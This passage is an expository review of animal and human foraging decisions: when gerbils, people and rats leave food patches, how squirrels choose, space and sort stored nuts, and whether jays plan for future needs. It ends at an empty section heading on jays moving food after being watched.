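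The researchers found support for the full incremental rule only in people, who stayed about 3.5 seconds longer in a display for each additional find. This correlation alone is weak evidence for the rule, because anyone who happens to stay longer will find more, so the researchers simulated foragers whose finds had no influence on when they left. The simulated people stayed only 2.1 seconds longer per find, less than real people did, while the simulated gerbils stayed 5.5 seconds longer, more than real gerbils did.

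But the simulation assumed that finds keep coming at the initial rate. As a display runs out of targets, later finds take longer, so the seconds per find rise even if finds don't affect the decision to leave. The evidence for an incremental rule in people is therefore weaker than it looks. In a separate analysis, each reward sharply lowered the chance of leaving in both species. For gerbils, this is compatible with a fixed giving-up time, which is itself a mild incremental rule.

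The species differed most clearly in how well they timed their departures. Gerbils left at about the right moment or slightly early. The more patient half of the people waited 10.4 seconds after their last find, compared with 4.1 seconds for the rest, and left when their rate of reward was well below average. In the ordinary laboratory, people who stayed longer on average tended to earn less in total (correlation −0.72). The researchers had told the people beforehand that searching a display exhaustively would lower their earnings. They had trained the gerbils intensively but given the people only brief practice, so the difference may have more to do with experience than with species.

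### A hundred people fishing

*Patch leaving in humans* (Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd, 2008) used a larger experiment to test whether people can fit their leaving rule to how food is distributed. In it, 100 people played a fishing game for 45 minutes, earning 20 euro cents per fish. Fish surfaced at random, at a rate proportional to the number left in the pond, and players could move to a new pond at any time. Ponds held 9.7 fish on average. For some players nearly all ponds held the same number, for others the numbers followed a Poisson distribution, and for the rest the fish were clumped.

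According to Iwasa and colleagues' theory, a catch should have prolonged a player's stay only where fish were clumped. But each catch was associated with about 19 more seconds at the pond, with no significant difference between the habitats. Almost all the players behaved as if fish were clumped. They visited a median of only 14 ponds, which may have been too few to learn how the fish were distributed.

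Players did learn something about timing. Their chance of leaving at any given moment was 1.6 times higher at ponds they entered near the end of the game than at those they entered after 15 minutes. They also tended to leave sooner if the previous pond had been good, though this effect was barely significant. Whether a catch made players stay longer or leave sooner seems to have been fixed from the start, while the length of their stay changed with experience.

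The screen showed how many fish a player had caught at the current pond, but this number had no detectable effect once Hutchinson and colleagues took waiting times into account. The time since the last catch, the wait before that catch, and the total time at the pond did have an effect. When asked which cues they had used "very often", 58 players chose the time since the last catch and 29 chose the number of fish. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that several animal studies report an effect of the number of finds without checking whether waiting time explains it. The gerbil study is open to the same doubt, since its analysis of departures included the number of rewards and the latest gaps between them, but not the current wait.

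A fifth of all departures came within four seconds of a catch. No player left after a constant number of fish, although that rule would also produce departures right after a catch. These departures usually followed a long wait, with a median of 45 seconds before the catch, compared with 21 seconds for other departures. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that players who had waited in vain promised themselves to leave after the next fish, because leaving at once would have "wasted" the wait. They call this a possible case of the Concorde fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what they have already put into it. The catch might also have reminded players to think about moving.

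Of the 100 players, 96 stayed longer on average than they would have under the best policy. The table compares their stays with those under that policy and with those of an impatient player who cares only about how soon the next fish will come.

| Ponds and travel time | Best average stay | Actual stay | Impatient player's stay | Share of best catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly identical, 25 s | 100 s | 168 s | 181 s | 84% |
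| Randomly stocked, 25 s | 103 s | 183 s | 188 s | 86% |
| Clumped, 25 s | 65 s | 207 s | 182 s | 73% |
| Clumped, 15 s | 47 s | 170 s | 133 s | 72% |

The best fixed giving-up time would have earned 88 to 97 percent of the maximum, so these players did worse than one of the simplest rules. Intake changes little near the optimum, but their errors were large enough to lose a good deal of food.

### Why foragers stay too long

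Nonacs reviewed 26 studies that could show whether animals stayed too long or left too early. Animals mostly stayed too long in 19 studies and mostly left too early in two. Both errors were about equally common in another two, and animals left when predicted in the remaining three. If foragers were merely imprecise, the errors should be more evenly divided. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* argues that overstaying probably has several causes, the most general being that animals have goals besides food.

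Nonacs's own explanation is hunger and danger. In the simulations, a predator lies in wait in some of the patches. A forager has a 10 percent chance of being killed in its first period in a new patch. The longer it survives there, the more likely it is that the patch is safe, and after ten periods the risk is down to 1.4 percent. Moving adds a 5 percent risk, so a forager that changes patches has about a one in seven chance of dying by the end of its first period in the new one. It does better to stay until the old patch is nearly empty. A forager that maximised its intake rate survived only 21 percent as well as one using the best strategy, compared with 98 percent under conditions close to the theorem's assumptions.

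This seems to contradict Brown's view that danger is a reason to leave a patch sooner. They differ because Nonacs's patches get safer during a visit. When Nonacs kept the risk in patches constant, removed the extra risk of travel and added a refuge without food, the foragers spent 48 percent of their time in the refuge, compared with 0.5 percent when the predator was an ambusher. Nonacs suggests that desert rodents might stay longer in each patch to avoid rattlesnakes, and hide to avoid owls.

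The simulated foragers also tended to leave less food behind when they had large energy reserves. In experiments, blue jays that had eaten beforehand likewise overstayed even more. Danger and hunger can't directly explain why people overstay in a computer game, though people might have inherited a reluctance to move on. Hutchinson and colleagues also considered whether their players stayed because they feared that the game would end during a journey. This fear could explain how long they stayed only if they expected an even chance of the game ending within 14 to 36 seconds.

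Random variation in choice can explain some overstaying. In the worked example, a forager whose stays are equally likely to last 5 seconds less or 5 seconds more than intended does best to aim for 13.2 seconds instead of 11.5, because leaving late reduces its intake less than leaving early. That would explain a modest excess, but not why players stayed 170 seconds when 47 was best.

Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, tested whether departures really are random in this sense. They reanalysed data from 39 people collecting virtual milk, 29 people collecting virtual berries and eight rats pressing levers for sugar water. All three groups overstayed on average. The length of a person's or rat's stays in the same type of patch typically varied by 20 to 50 percent of the average. In their model, the chance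 of leaving at each moment is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(c + Br)),

where r is the current reward, B is the weight the forager gives it, and c is a constant bias towards staying or leaving. As r falls, leaving becomes more likely.

In the two human games, rewards fell exponentially, so once a rich patch had fallen to a poor patch's starting level, it yielded the same sequence of rewards. In the milk game, the richest patches took 7.6 seconds to fall to the level at which the poorest began. If players rarely leave during those seconds, the model predicts that they will leave the richest patches 7.6 seconds later than the poorest, on average, but that their leaving times will vary no more. The players' stays did vary by about the same amount in every type of patch, whereas in most timing tasks longer times vary more.

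When rewards fall linearly, as the rats' did, giving more weight to reward makes the chance of leaving climb more steeply, so the length of stays varies less. The fitted weight was higher in the poor environment, where the rats' stays were longer but less variable. These results support random choice as the source of the variation.

They do less to explain overstaying. Scholey and colleagues suggest that foragers set B from the average reward in the environment and set it too high. But they estimated B from the same stays it is supposed to explain, and with other values of B the model predicts leaving at the optimal time. The proposal also doesn't explain why foragers in so many species would set B too high.

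Discounting, which means valuing a reward less the longer it takes to arrive, does predict the direction. The next item in the current patch usually comes soon, while everything in a new patch comes only after a journey. The impatient player in the table is an extreme case. In a pond that began with ten fish, the best policy is to leave after the fourth catch. With five fish left, the next one takes 40 seconds, while travelling to a new pond and catching the first fish there would take about 46 seconds on average. The impatient player therefore stays, and leaves only after the sixth catch.

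This comes fairly close to the players' average stays but does not explain how catches affected them. Where ponds were nearly identical, an impatient player should leave sooner after quick catches, but real players stayed longer. Hutchinson and colleagues consider the evidence for this explanation only suggestive.

Another way to test discounting is to give the same animals a standard choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. If impatience causes overstaying, one measure of it should predict behaviour in both tasks. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* argues that earlier attempts failed partly because they counted only the next reward, when leaving a patch also changes all the rewards that follow. Under a more flexible form of discounting, the rats in that study appeared similarly short-sighted in both tasks. By contrast, *Monkeys Are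 More Patient in a Foraging Task* reports that four monkeys that did both tasks were more patient when foraging, so predictions based on their impatience in the standard task would overestimate how long they stay in a patch.

Scholey and colleagues credit a 2015 study by Sara Constantino and Nathaniel Daw with the related explanation that risk aversion makes an unknown new patch seem less valuable than the current one. A constant dislike of risk is unlikely to fully explain why rats overstay. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025) let rats move between a steady patch and a variable one with the same average reward. The rats spent more time in the steady patch when travel was short and divided their time equally when it was long, yet they still overstayed.

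*Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning* (Harhen and Bornstein, 2023) attributes overstaying to learning. In its model, a forager doesn't know how many kinds of patch there are and has to infer this from experience. The less certain it is, the less it counts on future rewards, so it stays with the patch it knows. This is also discounting, but the discount depends on uncertainty and should shrink as the forager learns.

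Experience should therefore reduce overstaying, a drop that a fixed level of impatience does not predict. The fishing players did leave sooner as the game went on. But the people and rats in Scholey and colleagues' data had practised beforehand and still overstayed, and their stays varied as much in the second half of their time in an environment as in the first. Uncertainty about the structure of the environment probably contributes most early on. An experimenter could separate this uncertainty from impatience by telling some players exactly what kinds of patch exist and seeing whether they leave sooner.

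### Neurons that fire more as departure approaches

Brain recordings might identify the rule more directly. In 2011 Benjamin Hayden, John Pearson and Michael Platt published recordings from neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, while monkeys foraged for juice. At each choice, a monkey could stay for a reward that shrank each time it stayed, or accept a delay, which simulated travel, to restore the reward to its full size.

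The neurons fired briefly at each choice, and their response grew each time the monkey stayed. The monkey left when the response reached a certain level, which was higher when travel took longer. Researchers often describe this as a decision variable rising to a threshold.

Several of the rules in dispute would produce the same rise in firing. Each time a monkey stayed, more time passed, its reward count went up by one and the next reward got smaller. A signal that tracked any of these would increase step by step until the monkey left, and so would a planner's comparison between staying and leaving. In the random-choice model, which has no threshold, the chance of leaving still rises as rewards shrink, so neurons that tracked this chance would also fire more before a departure. The effect of travel time rules out a timer that doesn't depend on travel time, but it doesn't show whether the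 monkey had learned a different setting for each delay or was thinking ahead.

In theory, too, different mechanisms can produce a threshold. In the running-total model, both incremental and decremental rules end at one. Kilpatrick and colleagues model the decision to leave as evidence building up to a threshold, and they point out that an animal could approximate this physically, for example by the passage of food through its gut.

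Giving an unexpected drop of juice at a fixed moment in the visit would distinguish between some of the candidate explanations. The drop should lower the activity under an incremental rule, raise it under a counting rule, and have no effect if the activity only tracks time since arrival. This test requires rewards at irregular times, as in the mouse experiment, and the mouse researchers noted in 2025 that nobody knew how these neurons behave under such conditions.

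## Squirrels and other hoarders: storing food by rule

Many animals gather more food than they eat and store the rest, sometimes for months. North American red squirrels pile up conifer cones in a few central larders and defend them. Grey squirrels, fox squirrels and many tits and jays scatter-hoard, hiding food in many small, separate places that they leave unguarded. At least 1,279 plant species rely on scatter-hoarders to spread their seeds, as Zwolak, Clement and colleagues (2021) note in *Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding*.

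Hiding food uses time and energy, and other animals may take the food before the owner returns. A rule for storing food can therefore persist only if the animals that follow it recover enough of what they hide.

### Who gets the stored food

A 1978 model by Malte Andersson and John Krebs implies that scatter-hoarding can evolve when the owner of a cache is substantially more likely than other foragers to recover it.

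In a simple example, ten birds share a wood. Nine of them hide 100 seeds each, using the energy of 10 seeds to do so, and the tenth hides nothing. Over the winter the birds find all 900 seeds, and each bird is equally good at finding any seed. Each eats 90, so each hoarder nets 80 and the idler nets 90. If offspring inherit these habits, idlers will spread and storing will disappear, even though ten hoarders would net 90 each and ten idlers would have nothing.

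Now suppose an owner is three times as likely as any other bird to find a seed it hid. Each hoarder recovers 25 of its own seeds and takes about 67 from the other hoarders, which leaves a net 82. The idler gets only 75. Storing does better than idling when

p(owner) − p(other) > c,

where the two chances are those of the owner and of any one other bird finding a given seed, and c is the energy used to hide a seed as a fraction of the energy in it. With c at 0.1, as here, an owner has to be at least 2.1 times as likely as another bird to find its seed. If hiding a seed used twice as much energy, it would have to be 3.5 times as likely.

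Zwolak and colleagues report that in most studies of rodents, owners were two to four times as likely as naive animals to recover a store. That is close to the margin in this example. Some birds with specialised spatial memory have a much larger advantage. Jacobs and Liman (1991) point out in *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts* that grey squirrels often store nuts in areas that overlap with those of other squirrels, and that they can smell buried nuts. Since its neighbours can smell the nuts too, an owner can gain an advantage by remembering where it buried them, but not by smell.

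Thieves still take a lot of the stored food. Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003), in *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*, found that they often take 2 to 30 percent of stored items per day. Even at 2 percent, only 16 percent of a store would be left after 90 days. They suggested that hoarders with overlapping ranges steal from each other, so each recovers its losses from its neighbours' stores. This explains how a hoarder can survive being robbed, but the idler in the example also steals, without having hidden anything.

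Living in small groups partly solves this problem. In a flock of four birds that are all equally good at finding seeds, a bird that hides 100 seeds gets 25 of them back, for effort equivalent to 10 seeds. An idler in the same flock does even better, but the hoarder is still better off than if it had stored nothing, and natural selection also depends on how it does compared with birds in other flocks. Brodin, Lundborg and Clark (2001), in *The effect of dominance on food hoarding*, cite a 1998 model by Smulders in which storing evolves even though hoarders are no better than other birds at finding the seeds they hid.

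In the model by Brodin and colleagues, birds also differ in rank, and a dominant bird can rob a subordinate but not the reverse. Without an advantage for owners, the dominant should store nothing. With an advantage of four to one, it should store about 23,000 items over the autumn and the subordinate about 32,000. Brodin and colleagues knew of no species in which high-ranking birds refrain from storing, which suggests that owners usually have an advantage.

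### Eat it or bury it

Whether a grey squirrel in eastern North America eats an acorn or buries it depends largely on the kind of oak. Acorns of the white oak group sprout soon after they fall, and sprouting uses up the food inside. Acorns of the red oak group stay dormant until they have been through a cold spell. They also contain about twice as much fat and more tannin, which is bitter.

In 1996, Leila Hadj-Chikh, Michael Steele and Peter Smallwood compared two explanations for the squirrels' choices. Squirrels might store food that keeps well, or they might store food that takes long to eat, because eating a large acorn on the spot takes time they could spend collecting others. In six trials, the researchers offered wild squirrels in Pennsylvania acorns that differed in both respects. The squirrels preferred to store red oak acorns regardless of size, according to Steele and Yi's 2020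 review, *Squirrel-Seed Interactions*.

Fat or tannin might still explain this preference. In *The Ultimate Basis of the Caching Preferences of Rodents*, Smallwood, Steele and Faeth (2001) proposed that its main advantage is avoiding germination, and tested that against two alternatives. Squirrels are much less likely to store an acorn once its dormancy has ended, which supports their view. Steele and Yi attribute this to chemical cues hidden by wax in the shell until dormancy ends. A squirrel can therefore choose well by burying any acorn that doesn't smell of sprouting, without knowing what happens to a sprouting acorn underground.

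Squirrels do store some white oak acorns, but they usually scrape out the embryo with their incisors first. This kills the acorn, which can then last up to six months in the ground. Biologists have reported the habit in six species of squirrel.

In a 2006 study, Steele and other researchers tested how much of this behaviour is inborn. They raised grey squirrels without any exposure to acorns and compared them with wild-caught squirrels in captivity. Both groups preferred to store red oak acorns. The inexperienced squirrels also tried to remove the embryos of white oak acorns, but they often gnawed at the wrong end or didn't bite deep enough. The choice of acorn and the urge to bite seem to be inborn, while the technique improves with practice. The inexperienced squirrels can't have learned what removing an embryo achieves, since they had never stored an acorn.

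Xiao and Zhang (2012), in *Behavioural responses to acorn germination by tree squirrels in an old forest*, found similar behaviour in the wild. They worked in a forest in southwest China where white oaks had died out at least several hundred years earlier. They put out 21 batches of 50 tagged acorns for Asian red-cheeked squirrels and dug up the ones the squirrels buried. When a batch held only sprouted white oak acorns, the squirrels had removed the embryo from 95 percent of those they stored, compared with 3 percent for unsprouted ones.

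Biting out the embryo usually keeps an acorn from germinating normally. Xiao and Zhang buried acorns that three species of squirrel had bitten this way, and after three months no more than 20 percent had germinated normally, compared with 88 percent of intact acorns. The squirrels in this forest probably hadn't learned the habit from experience, but white oaks grow about 5 kilometres from the forest's edge, so a few squirrels that moved in from outside could have learned it there.

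The preference for storing dormant acorns was less consistent. When the squirrels were offered unsprouted white oak acorns alongside those of one dormant species, they stored 37 percent of the white oak acorns and 64 percent of the dormant ones. When the white oak acorns had sprouted, the squirrels stored 48 percent of them and only 20 percent of the dormant ones. They showed no clear preference when offered another dormant species. This inconsistency may be partly because a squirrel that can stop an acorn from growing has less reason to avoid storing it.

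The two responses are easier to tell apart in Mexican grey squirrels. In 18 trials with six red oak and five white oak species, the squirrels preferred to store larger acorns from either group, but consistently removed the embryos from white oak acorns. Steele suggests that stores need not last as long in a milder climate. The trials show only that the squirrel responds to some cue of sprouting, although Steele and Yi write that it is clearly aware of perishability. Natural selection could adjust its responses to size and to sprouting separately, much as it can adjust how fast a wasp's tendency to stay fades.

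### How far apart

A thief that finds one nut can search the ground nearby for more, so nuts buried close together are easier to steal. But spreading them out means the squirrel has to travel farther. Martin Stapanian and Christopher Smith modelled this trade-off for fox squirrels in 1978, and *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density* describes the same trade-off for Eurasian red squirrels.

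The following numbers are invented for illustration. A squirrel spreads 100 nuts evenly over a circle around a tree, with s metres between neighbouring nuts. The average round trip is about 7.5s metres. Suppose each metre travelled uses 1 percent of the food in a small nut, and thieves miss a share s²/(s² + 4) of the nuts. The last two columns show how much of a nut's food is left after theft and travel, for a small nut and for one with three times as much food.

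| Spacing | Nuts that thieves miss | Net food, small nut | Net food, large nut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m | 50% | 35% | 45% |
| 4 m | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| 6 m | 90% | 45% | 75% |
| 8 m | 94% | 34% | 74% |
| 10 m | 96% | 21% | 71% |

Small nuts should lie about 4 metres apart and large ones between 6 and 7. For large nuts, any spacing from 4 to 10 metres gives at least 93 percent of the best result, so a squirrel doesn't have to judge the distance precisely. It could carry heavier nuts further from the tree, which spreads them over more ground. Steele and Yi report that grey squirrels do carry larger acorns further.

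In *Density-Dependent Survival of Scatterhoarded Nuts*, Stapanian and Smith (1984) tested the model's prediction that the food in a nut should influence how densely squirrels bury it. They buried walnuts and two kinds of acorn at different densities, repeating the experiment in three years and in three seasons of one year. The nuts' survival depended on both their species and their density, as the model assumes.

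Theft depends on distance from cover as well as distance from the tree. *Behavioral flexibility vs. rules of thumb* reports that thieves take fewer of a grey squirrel's nuts when the nuts are farther from cover, where the squirrel is also in more danger from predators. Grey squirrels bury their larger acorns in these open places, so they accept more danger for more valuable food.

### Nuts sorted by type

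A squirrel that has buried hundreds of nuts has to find them again. People remember a long list better if they group related items, which psychologists call chunking. Rats do something similar. In a twelve-arm maze, they collected their favourite food in fewer visits when each type of food was always in the same places.

Delgado and Jacobs (2017), in *Caching for where and what*, tested whether fox squirrels group their stores by type of nut. They ran 58 sessions with 45 wild squirrels on the University of California, Berkeley, campus. In each session they gave a squirrel 16 nuts, one at a time: four each of almonds, hazelnuts, pecans and walnuts. In some sessions they gave all four nuts of one type before starting the next, and in others they mixed the types. The squirrel either had to return to one place for each nut or received the next one where it had just buried the last.

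The researchers recorded each hiding place by GPS, drew an outline around the four nuts of each type, and measured how much the outlines overlapped. When the squirrels collected all their nuts from one place, the outlines overlapped little, even if the types came in mixed order. When the squirrels received each nut where they had buried the last one, nuts given in mixed order ended up in overlapping areas, and the squirrels seemed only to avoid ground they had already used in that session.

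Most of the evidence for grouping comes from the 15 sessions in which squirrels collected mixed nuts from a single place. When nuts of the same type come in a row, a squirrel that moves to fresh ground every few nuts will separate the types by accident. When the types are mixed, to group them it has to carry an almond back towards the earlier almonds after burying other nuts elsewhere.

Delgado and Jacobs considered whether the squirrels were sorting nuts by size, for example by carrying heavy ones further. Almonds and hazelnuts weigh almost the same, at 3.4 and 3.2 grams, so a rule based only on weight should have put them in similar places. But the areas where the squirrels stored them overlapped by only 12 percent when nuts came in runs and 21 percent when they were mixed. The areas for the two large nuts overlapped by 52 percent in runs, so size may still play some part.

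The squirrels could have produced this pattern by burying each nut near the last one of its kind. That takes memory of what they buried where, but not a plan for finding it later. The experiment didn't test whether grouping helps a squirrel to recover its nuts. Delgado and Jacobs suggest that squirrels stop grouping nuts by kind when the nuts come from many places, either because the grouping becomes too hard to remember or because it requires too much travel. A squirrel that was only minimising effort would also stop grouping them in that case.

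### What starts and stops hoarding

Delgado and Jacobs avoided running sessions in autumn because squirrels' storing is most stereotyped then. Day length is an obvious candidate for the cause of this seasonal change. Vinken (2024) explains in *Energy Management and Foraging Behaviour in Food Hoarding Paridae* that small northern tits have less daylight to feed in during winter and need more energy. An animal whose urge to store grows as the days get shorter will have food by winter even if it doesn't know winter is coming. Hormones could link the urge to day length or to hunger.

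Brodin (2000) argues in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way* that hoarding birds can carry less fat than other birds because they keep energy outside their bodies. They can also fatten quickly late in the afternoon by retrieving stored food, which lets them stay light and agile for most of the day. A bird can put on fat without foreseeing a cold night, and it may be able to hide seeds without foresight too.

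Hoarders also respond to how much food is currently available. Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues (2014), in *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, gave peanuts and hazelnuts to 10 fox squirrels in summer and 13 in autumn. The squirrels put more effort into storing each nut in summer, when food was scarcer, and less as they received more nuts during a session. Wein and Stephens, in *Caching economics*, found that captive blue jays stored more when their habitat was poor. A running average of recent intake, like the one a forager can use to decide when to leave a patch, would be enough to produce either response.

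A mouse can use fullness to decide whether to eat a seed or store it. In the model by Zwolak and colleagues, a mouse eats up to a certain number of seeds in autumn and stores all the others it finds. *Cache back*, by the wildlife charity PTES, retells the writer Phil Gates's story of a wood mouse that behaved much like this. It took 34 shelled hazelnuts that Gates laid out for it and stopped only when he ran out. The size of its store may eventually limit a mouse's hoarding, but 34 nuts were evidently too few.

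An animal can respond to any of these triggers without foreseeing winter. Some hoarders may still have foresight, and experiments on jays have tested for it directly.

### Holes without a back

Acorn woodpeckers of western North America usually wedge each acorn tightly into its own small hole in a tree or post. Relatives live together and share the store, and Vander Wall and Jenkins name the species as one of the few in which kinship can explain why the animals tolerate heavy losses. Sometimes, though, the birds push acorns through a hole into a hollow trunk or a house wall. The acorns drop out of reach, but the birds keep adding more.

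Pushing an acorn into any hole that fits works well as long as the hole has a back. If it has none, a bird that checked whether it could get the acorn out again would soon stop using the hole. Cases where birds keep filling such holes show that they can store food without this check, but not how often they make the mistake or how much food a group loses by it.

The squirrels' rules sometimes fail too. The red-cheeked squirrels in China sometimes removed the embryos of dormant acorns, which would have kept anyway. Mongolian oak acorns have embryos deeper inside and can still germinate after a squirrel's usual bites. Squirrels try to remove the embryo less often in this species, so their behavior may have adjusted to it.

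### Surplus: mistake or insurance?

Hoarders often leave much of their food uneaten. Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding* cites figures from two magazine articles suggesting that grey squirrels may recover as many as 95 percent of their nuts, but as few as 26 percent in years with a heavy crop. One explanation is that the urge to store does not switch off reliably when nuts are plentiful. The tireless wood mouse fits this explanation, but it is a single animal, and nobody reported what happened to its hazelnuts.

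The other explanation is that the extra nuts are insurance against theft. Suppose a squirrel needs 300 nuts to survive the winter, and thieves take 20 percent of its store in half of all winters and 70 percent in the rest. It has to bury 1,000 nuts to have 300 left after a winter of heavy theft. If thieves take only 20 percent, 800 will be left and the squirrel will eat 300. The other 500 might look like a mistake to an observer who dug them up in spring.

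But theft doesn't always make a larger store worthwhile. In the model by Brodin and colleagues, survival rises in proportion to the food a bird eats and falls with the effort of storing. The best store for the subordinate bird, if owners have no advantage, is

h = 1/k − h₀,

where k measures how quickly storing reduces survival and h₀ is the food available without any stores. If 1/k is 1,000 items and h₀ is 200, the bird should store 800, however long the dominant spends robbing it. The thief takes the same share of stored and other food, so it leaves the balance between them unchanged. If it took half of the stored food and none of the rest, the best store would fall to 600, because each hidden item would be worth less. Theft is a reason to store more when an animal needs some minimum to survive, as the squirrel with 300 nuts does, but not when each extra item helps equally.

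Variable harvests give another reason for large stores. In many tree species, all the trees in an area bear a heavy crop in the same year, called a mast year, and little in the years between. Zwolak and colleagues simulated mice that feed on beech seeds. Many mice starve between mast years, so few are left to steal stored seeds when the next big crop arrives. A mouse can then eat its fill and still have seeds to spare, so storing them hardly reduces its current reproduction. In the model, storing evolved more readily when crops varied more and mast years were further apart. A mouse or squirrel that stores a great deal in a mast year and recovers only part of it may therefore be following a good rule.

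Surplus food stored as insurance also loses value over time. In *The nutritional ecology of food hoarding by red squirrels*, Frank examined seeds of five conifer species that Mount Graham red squirrels store. All five became less nutritious in storage, and three no longer met the squirrels' minimum needs. A surplus of such seeds would be a poor reserve for a bad year much later.

An experimenter could test the insurance view by removing nuts from some squirrels' stores in autumn and leaving others alone. If the squirrels that lost nuts then stored more than the others, their surplus would be at least partly a response to theft. But they might only be following a rule to bury another nut whenever they find an empty hiding place.

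## Jays: do they plan for tomorrow or follow a storing rule

A squirrel that buries a nut in every empty hiding place it finds can survive the winter without foreseeing it. Many psychologists have suspected that the western scrub-jay, a North American member of the crow family that also hides food in many scattered places, plans ahead. In 2007, two experiments from the University of Cambridge seemed to show that these birds store food for a future need they do not feel at the time.

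### Acting for a need the animal does not feel

Psychologists call the opposing view the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes it as the claim that a nonhuman animal cannot act appropriately for a future event if doing so would meet a need it does not currently have. Under this hypothesis, a jay may look for food when it is hungry but should not prepare for tomorrow's hunger when it is full.

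To challenge the hypothesis, an experimenter has to make what the animal wants now differ from what it will want later. Acting for the later want isn't enough to show planning, because a well-fed squirrel that buries an acorn also acts for a need it doesn't feel. The animal's action also has to depend on something it has learned about its own future.

### The room without breakfast

Caroline Raby and colleagues housed eight scrub-jays in cages with a room at each end and a section between them. The birds went without food overnight and spent the first two hours of each morning shut in one of the end rooms. Only one of these rooms ever had breakfast in it. Each bird spent three mornings in each room. The experimenters gave the birds only powdered pine nuts, which jays can eat but not store.

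On the sixth evening the birds got whole pine nuts and could store them in sand-filled trays in both rooms. They stored an average of 16.3 nuts in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, reports that this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The birds had never stored food in this set-up before, so they could not have learned from recovering it that one room was the better choice.

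Yong (2008), in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*, writes that Raby saw another possible explanation, that the jays might have stored food in one room because they had come to associate it with hunger. In a second experiment, the jays therefore got breakfast in both rooms, always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When the birds could store both foods, they put more of each in the room that had lacked it.

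Sérgio Correia and colleagues separated present and future wants more directly by using specific satiety, in which an animal that has just eaten a lot of one food loses its appetite for it but still wants other foods. They fed jays one food before letting them store, and in one condition fed them a different food before letting them recover their stores. At recovery, these birds would want the food they had been tired of when storing. According to Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, Correia's team reported that jays preferred to store the food they would lack later, even when they had little desire for it at the time. Lucy Cheke and Nicola Clayton reported a similar result for Eurasian jays.

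Critics dispute the result of Correia's jay study as well as its explanation. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* cites Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, who argued that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

### Simpler explanations

Correia's birds stored and recovered food repeatedly, which gave them a chance to learn which foods to store. A jay that finds a food it now wants may remember storing it, and the reward may strengthen its tendency to store that food again. Amodio and colleagues call this the Mnemonic Association Hypothesis. It requires a good memory but no thought about the future, because the bird learns when it recovers its food.

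That explanation fails for Raby's birds, which stored food only once. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that they tend to store each food where they have not been finding it. Amodio and colleagues call this the Compensatory Caching Hypothesis. Such a rule would spread each food over many places, which limits losses to thieves. Wild American crows do something similar when they carry walnuts up to 2 kilometres from the trees before hiding them.

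They describe a possible mechanism in which the bird gives each place a weight for each food and lowers the weight whenever it finds that food there. Suppose both of Raby's rooms start with a weight of 1, each breakfast in a room lowers its weight by 31 percent, and the bird divides its nuts in proportion to the weights. After three breakfasts in one room, that room's weight is 0.33. A jay with 21.7 nuts then puts 16.3 in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, the same as the real averages. The 31 percent was chosen to fit those averages, so the match is no evidence that jays use this rule. But the example shows that a strong preference for the room without breakfast could come from the past three mornings alone, without any expectation about the next one.

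It takes both explanations to cover all the experiments. Using a different simple explanation for each result is open to Gould and Lewontin's complaint about untested stories, but each explanation makes its own predictions, which experimenters can test separately.

### A schedule that separates the rule from the plan

Raby's rooms never changed, so a room that had lacked food would lack it again. Amodio and colleagues removed this match between past and future in their experiment with Eurasian jays. Each bird visited three compartments in a repeating three-day cycle, while food appeared every other day. The table shows the schedule for birds that found food on the first day.

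| | Compartment A | Compartment B | Compartment C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days visited | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Food there | yes, no, yes | no, yes, no | yes, no, yes |
| Next visit, if the pattern continues | day 10, no food | day 11, food | day 12, no food |
| Spreading rule stores | less | more | less |
| Planner stores | more | less | more, if it looks three days ahead |

B has had food least often, so a bird that follows the spreading rule should prefer it. A planner should avoid B, because there will be breakfast at the next visit. For birds that found no food on the first day, both predictions reverse.

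Six birds took the test, three on each schedule. Of the three that started with food, one stored 3, 2 and 2 items in A, B and C, another stored 8, 7 and 7, and the third stored 9, 8 and 8. Each bird put only one more item in A, the compartment a planner should prefer, than in B or C, which is too small a difference to mean much. Of the other three birds, one stored 1, 0 and 1 items, another stored 6, 3 and 7, and the third stored 0, 1 and 7. The first two patterns fit the spreading rule, and the third partly fits it.

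Amodio and colleagues calculated how probable each of nine statistical models was, given the data. A model in which compartments made no difference had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the best version of the spreading rule and 0.002 for the best version of planning.

An earlier experiment used the same design but compared peanuts with macadamia nuts instead of food with no food. In the best-supported model, which had a probability of 0.997, each bird had a favourite food and stored it regardless of compartment. But one of the six birds stored nothing, and another stored a single item.

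These results are evidence against a large effect of either kind. As Amodio and colleagues acknowledge, they are weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because each bird had only one test. The birds also spent only 15 minutes in a compartment on each visit, compared with two hours in Raby's study. In addition, food in the wild seldom comes and goes on a two-day cycle.

The schedule also makes the spreading rule hard to detect. With the same 31 percent reduction per breakfast, a jay would put 42 percent of its food in B and 29 percent in each of the others, or about nine of 22 items in B and six or seven in each of A and C. The difference in Raby's stable rooms was three to one, so a rule strong enough to explain that result could easily go undetected in Amodio's test.

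Repeats of the breakfast test have given mixed results. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a review, reports that scrub-jays passed but Canada jays did not. The six Canada jays put their food where there had usually been some already, which neither planning nor the spreading rule predicts. In Raby's experiment, the difference between rooms was about 1.06 times its standard deviation across birds. If Canada jays had an equally large preference for the hungry room, a test with six birds would miss it almost half the time. However, a small sample can explain a missing effect more easily than a reversed one.

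### Moving food after being watched

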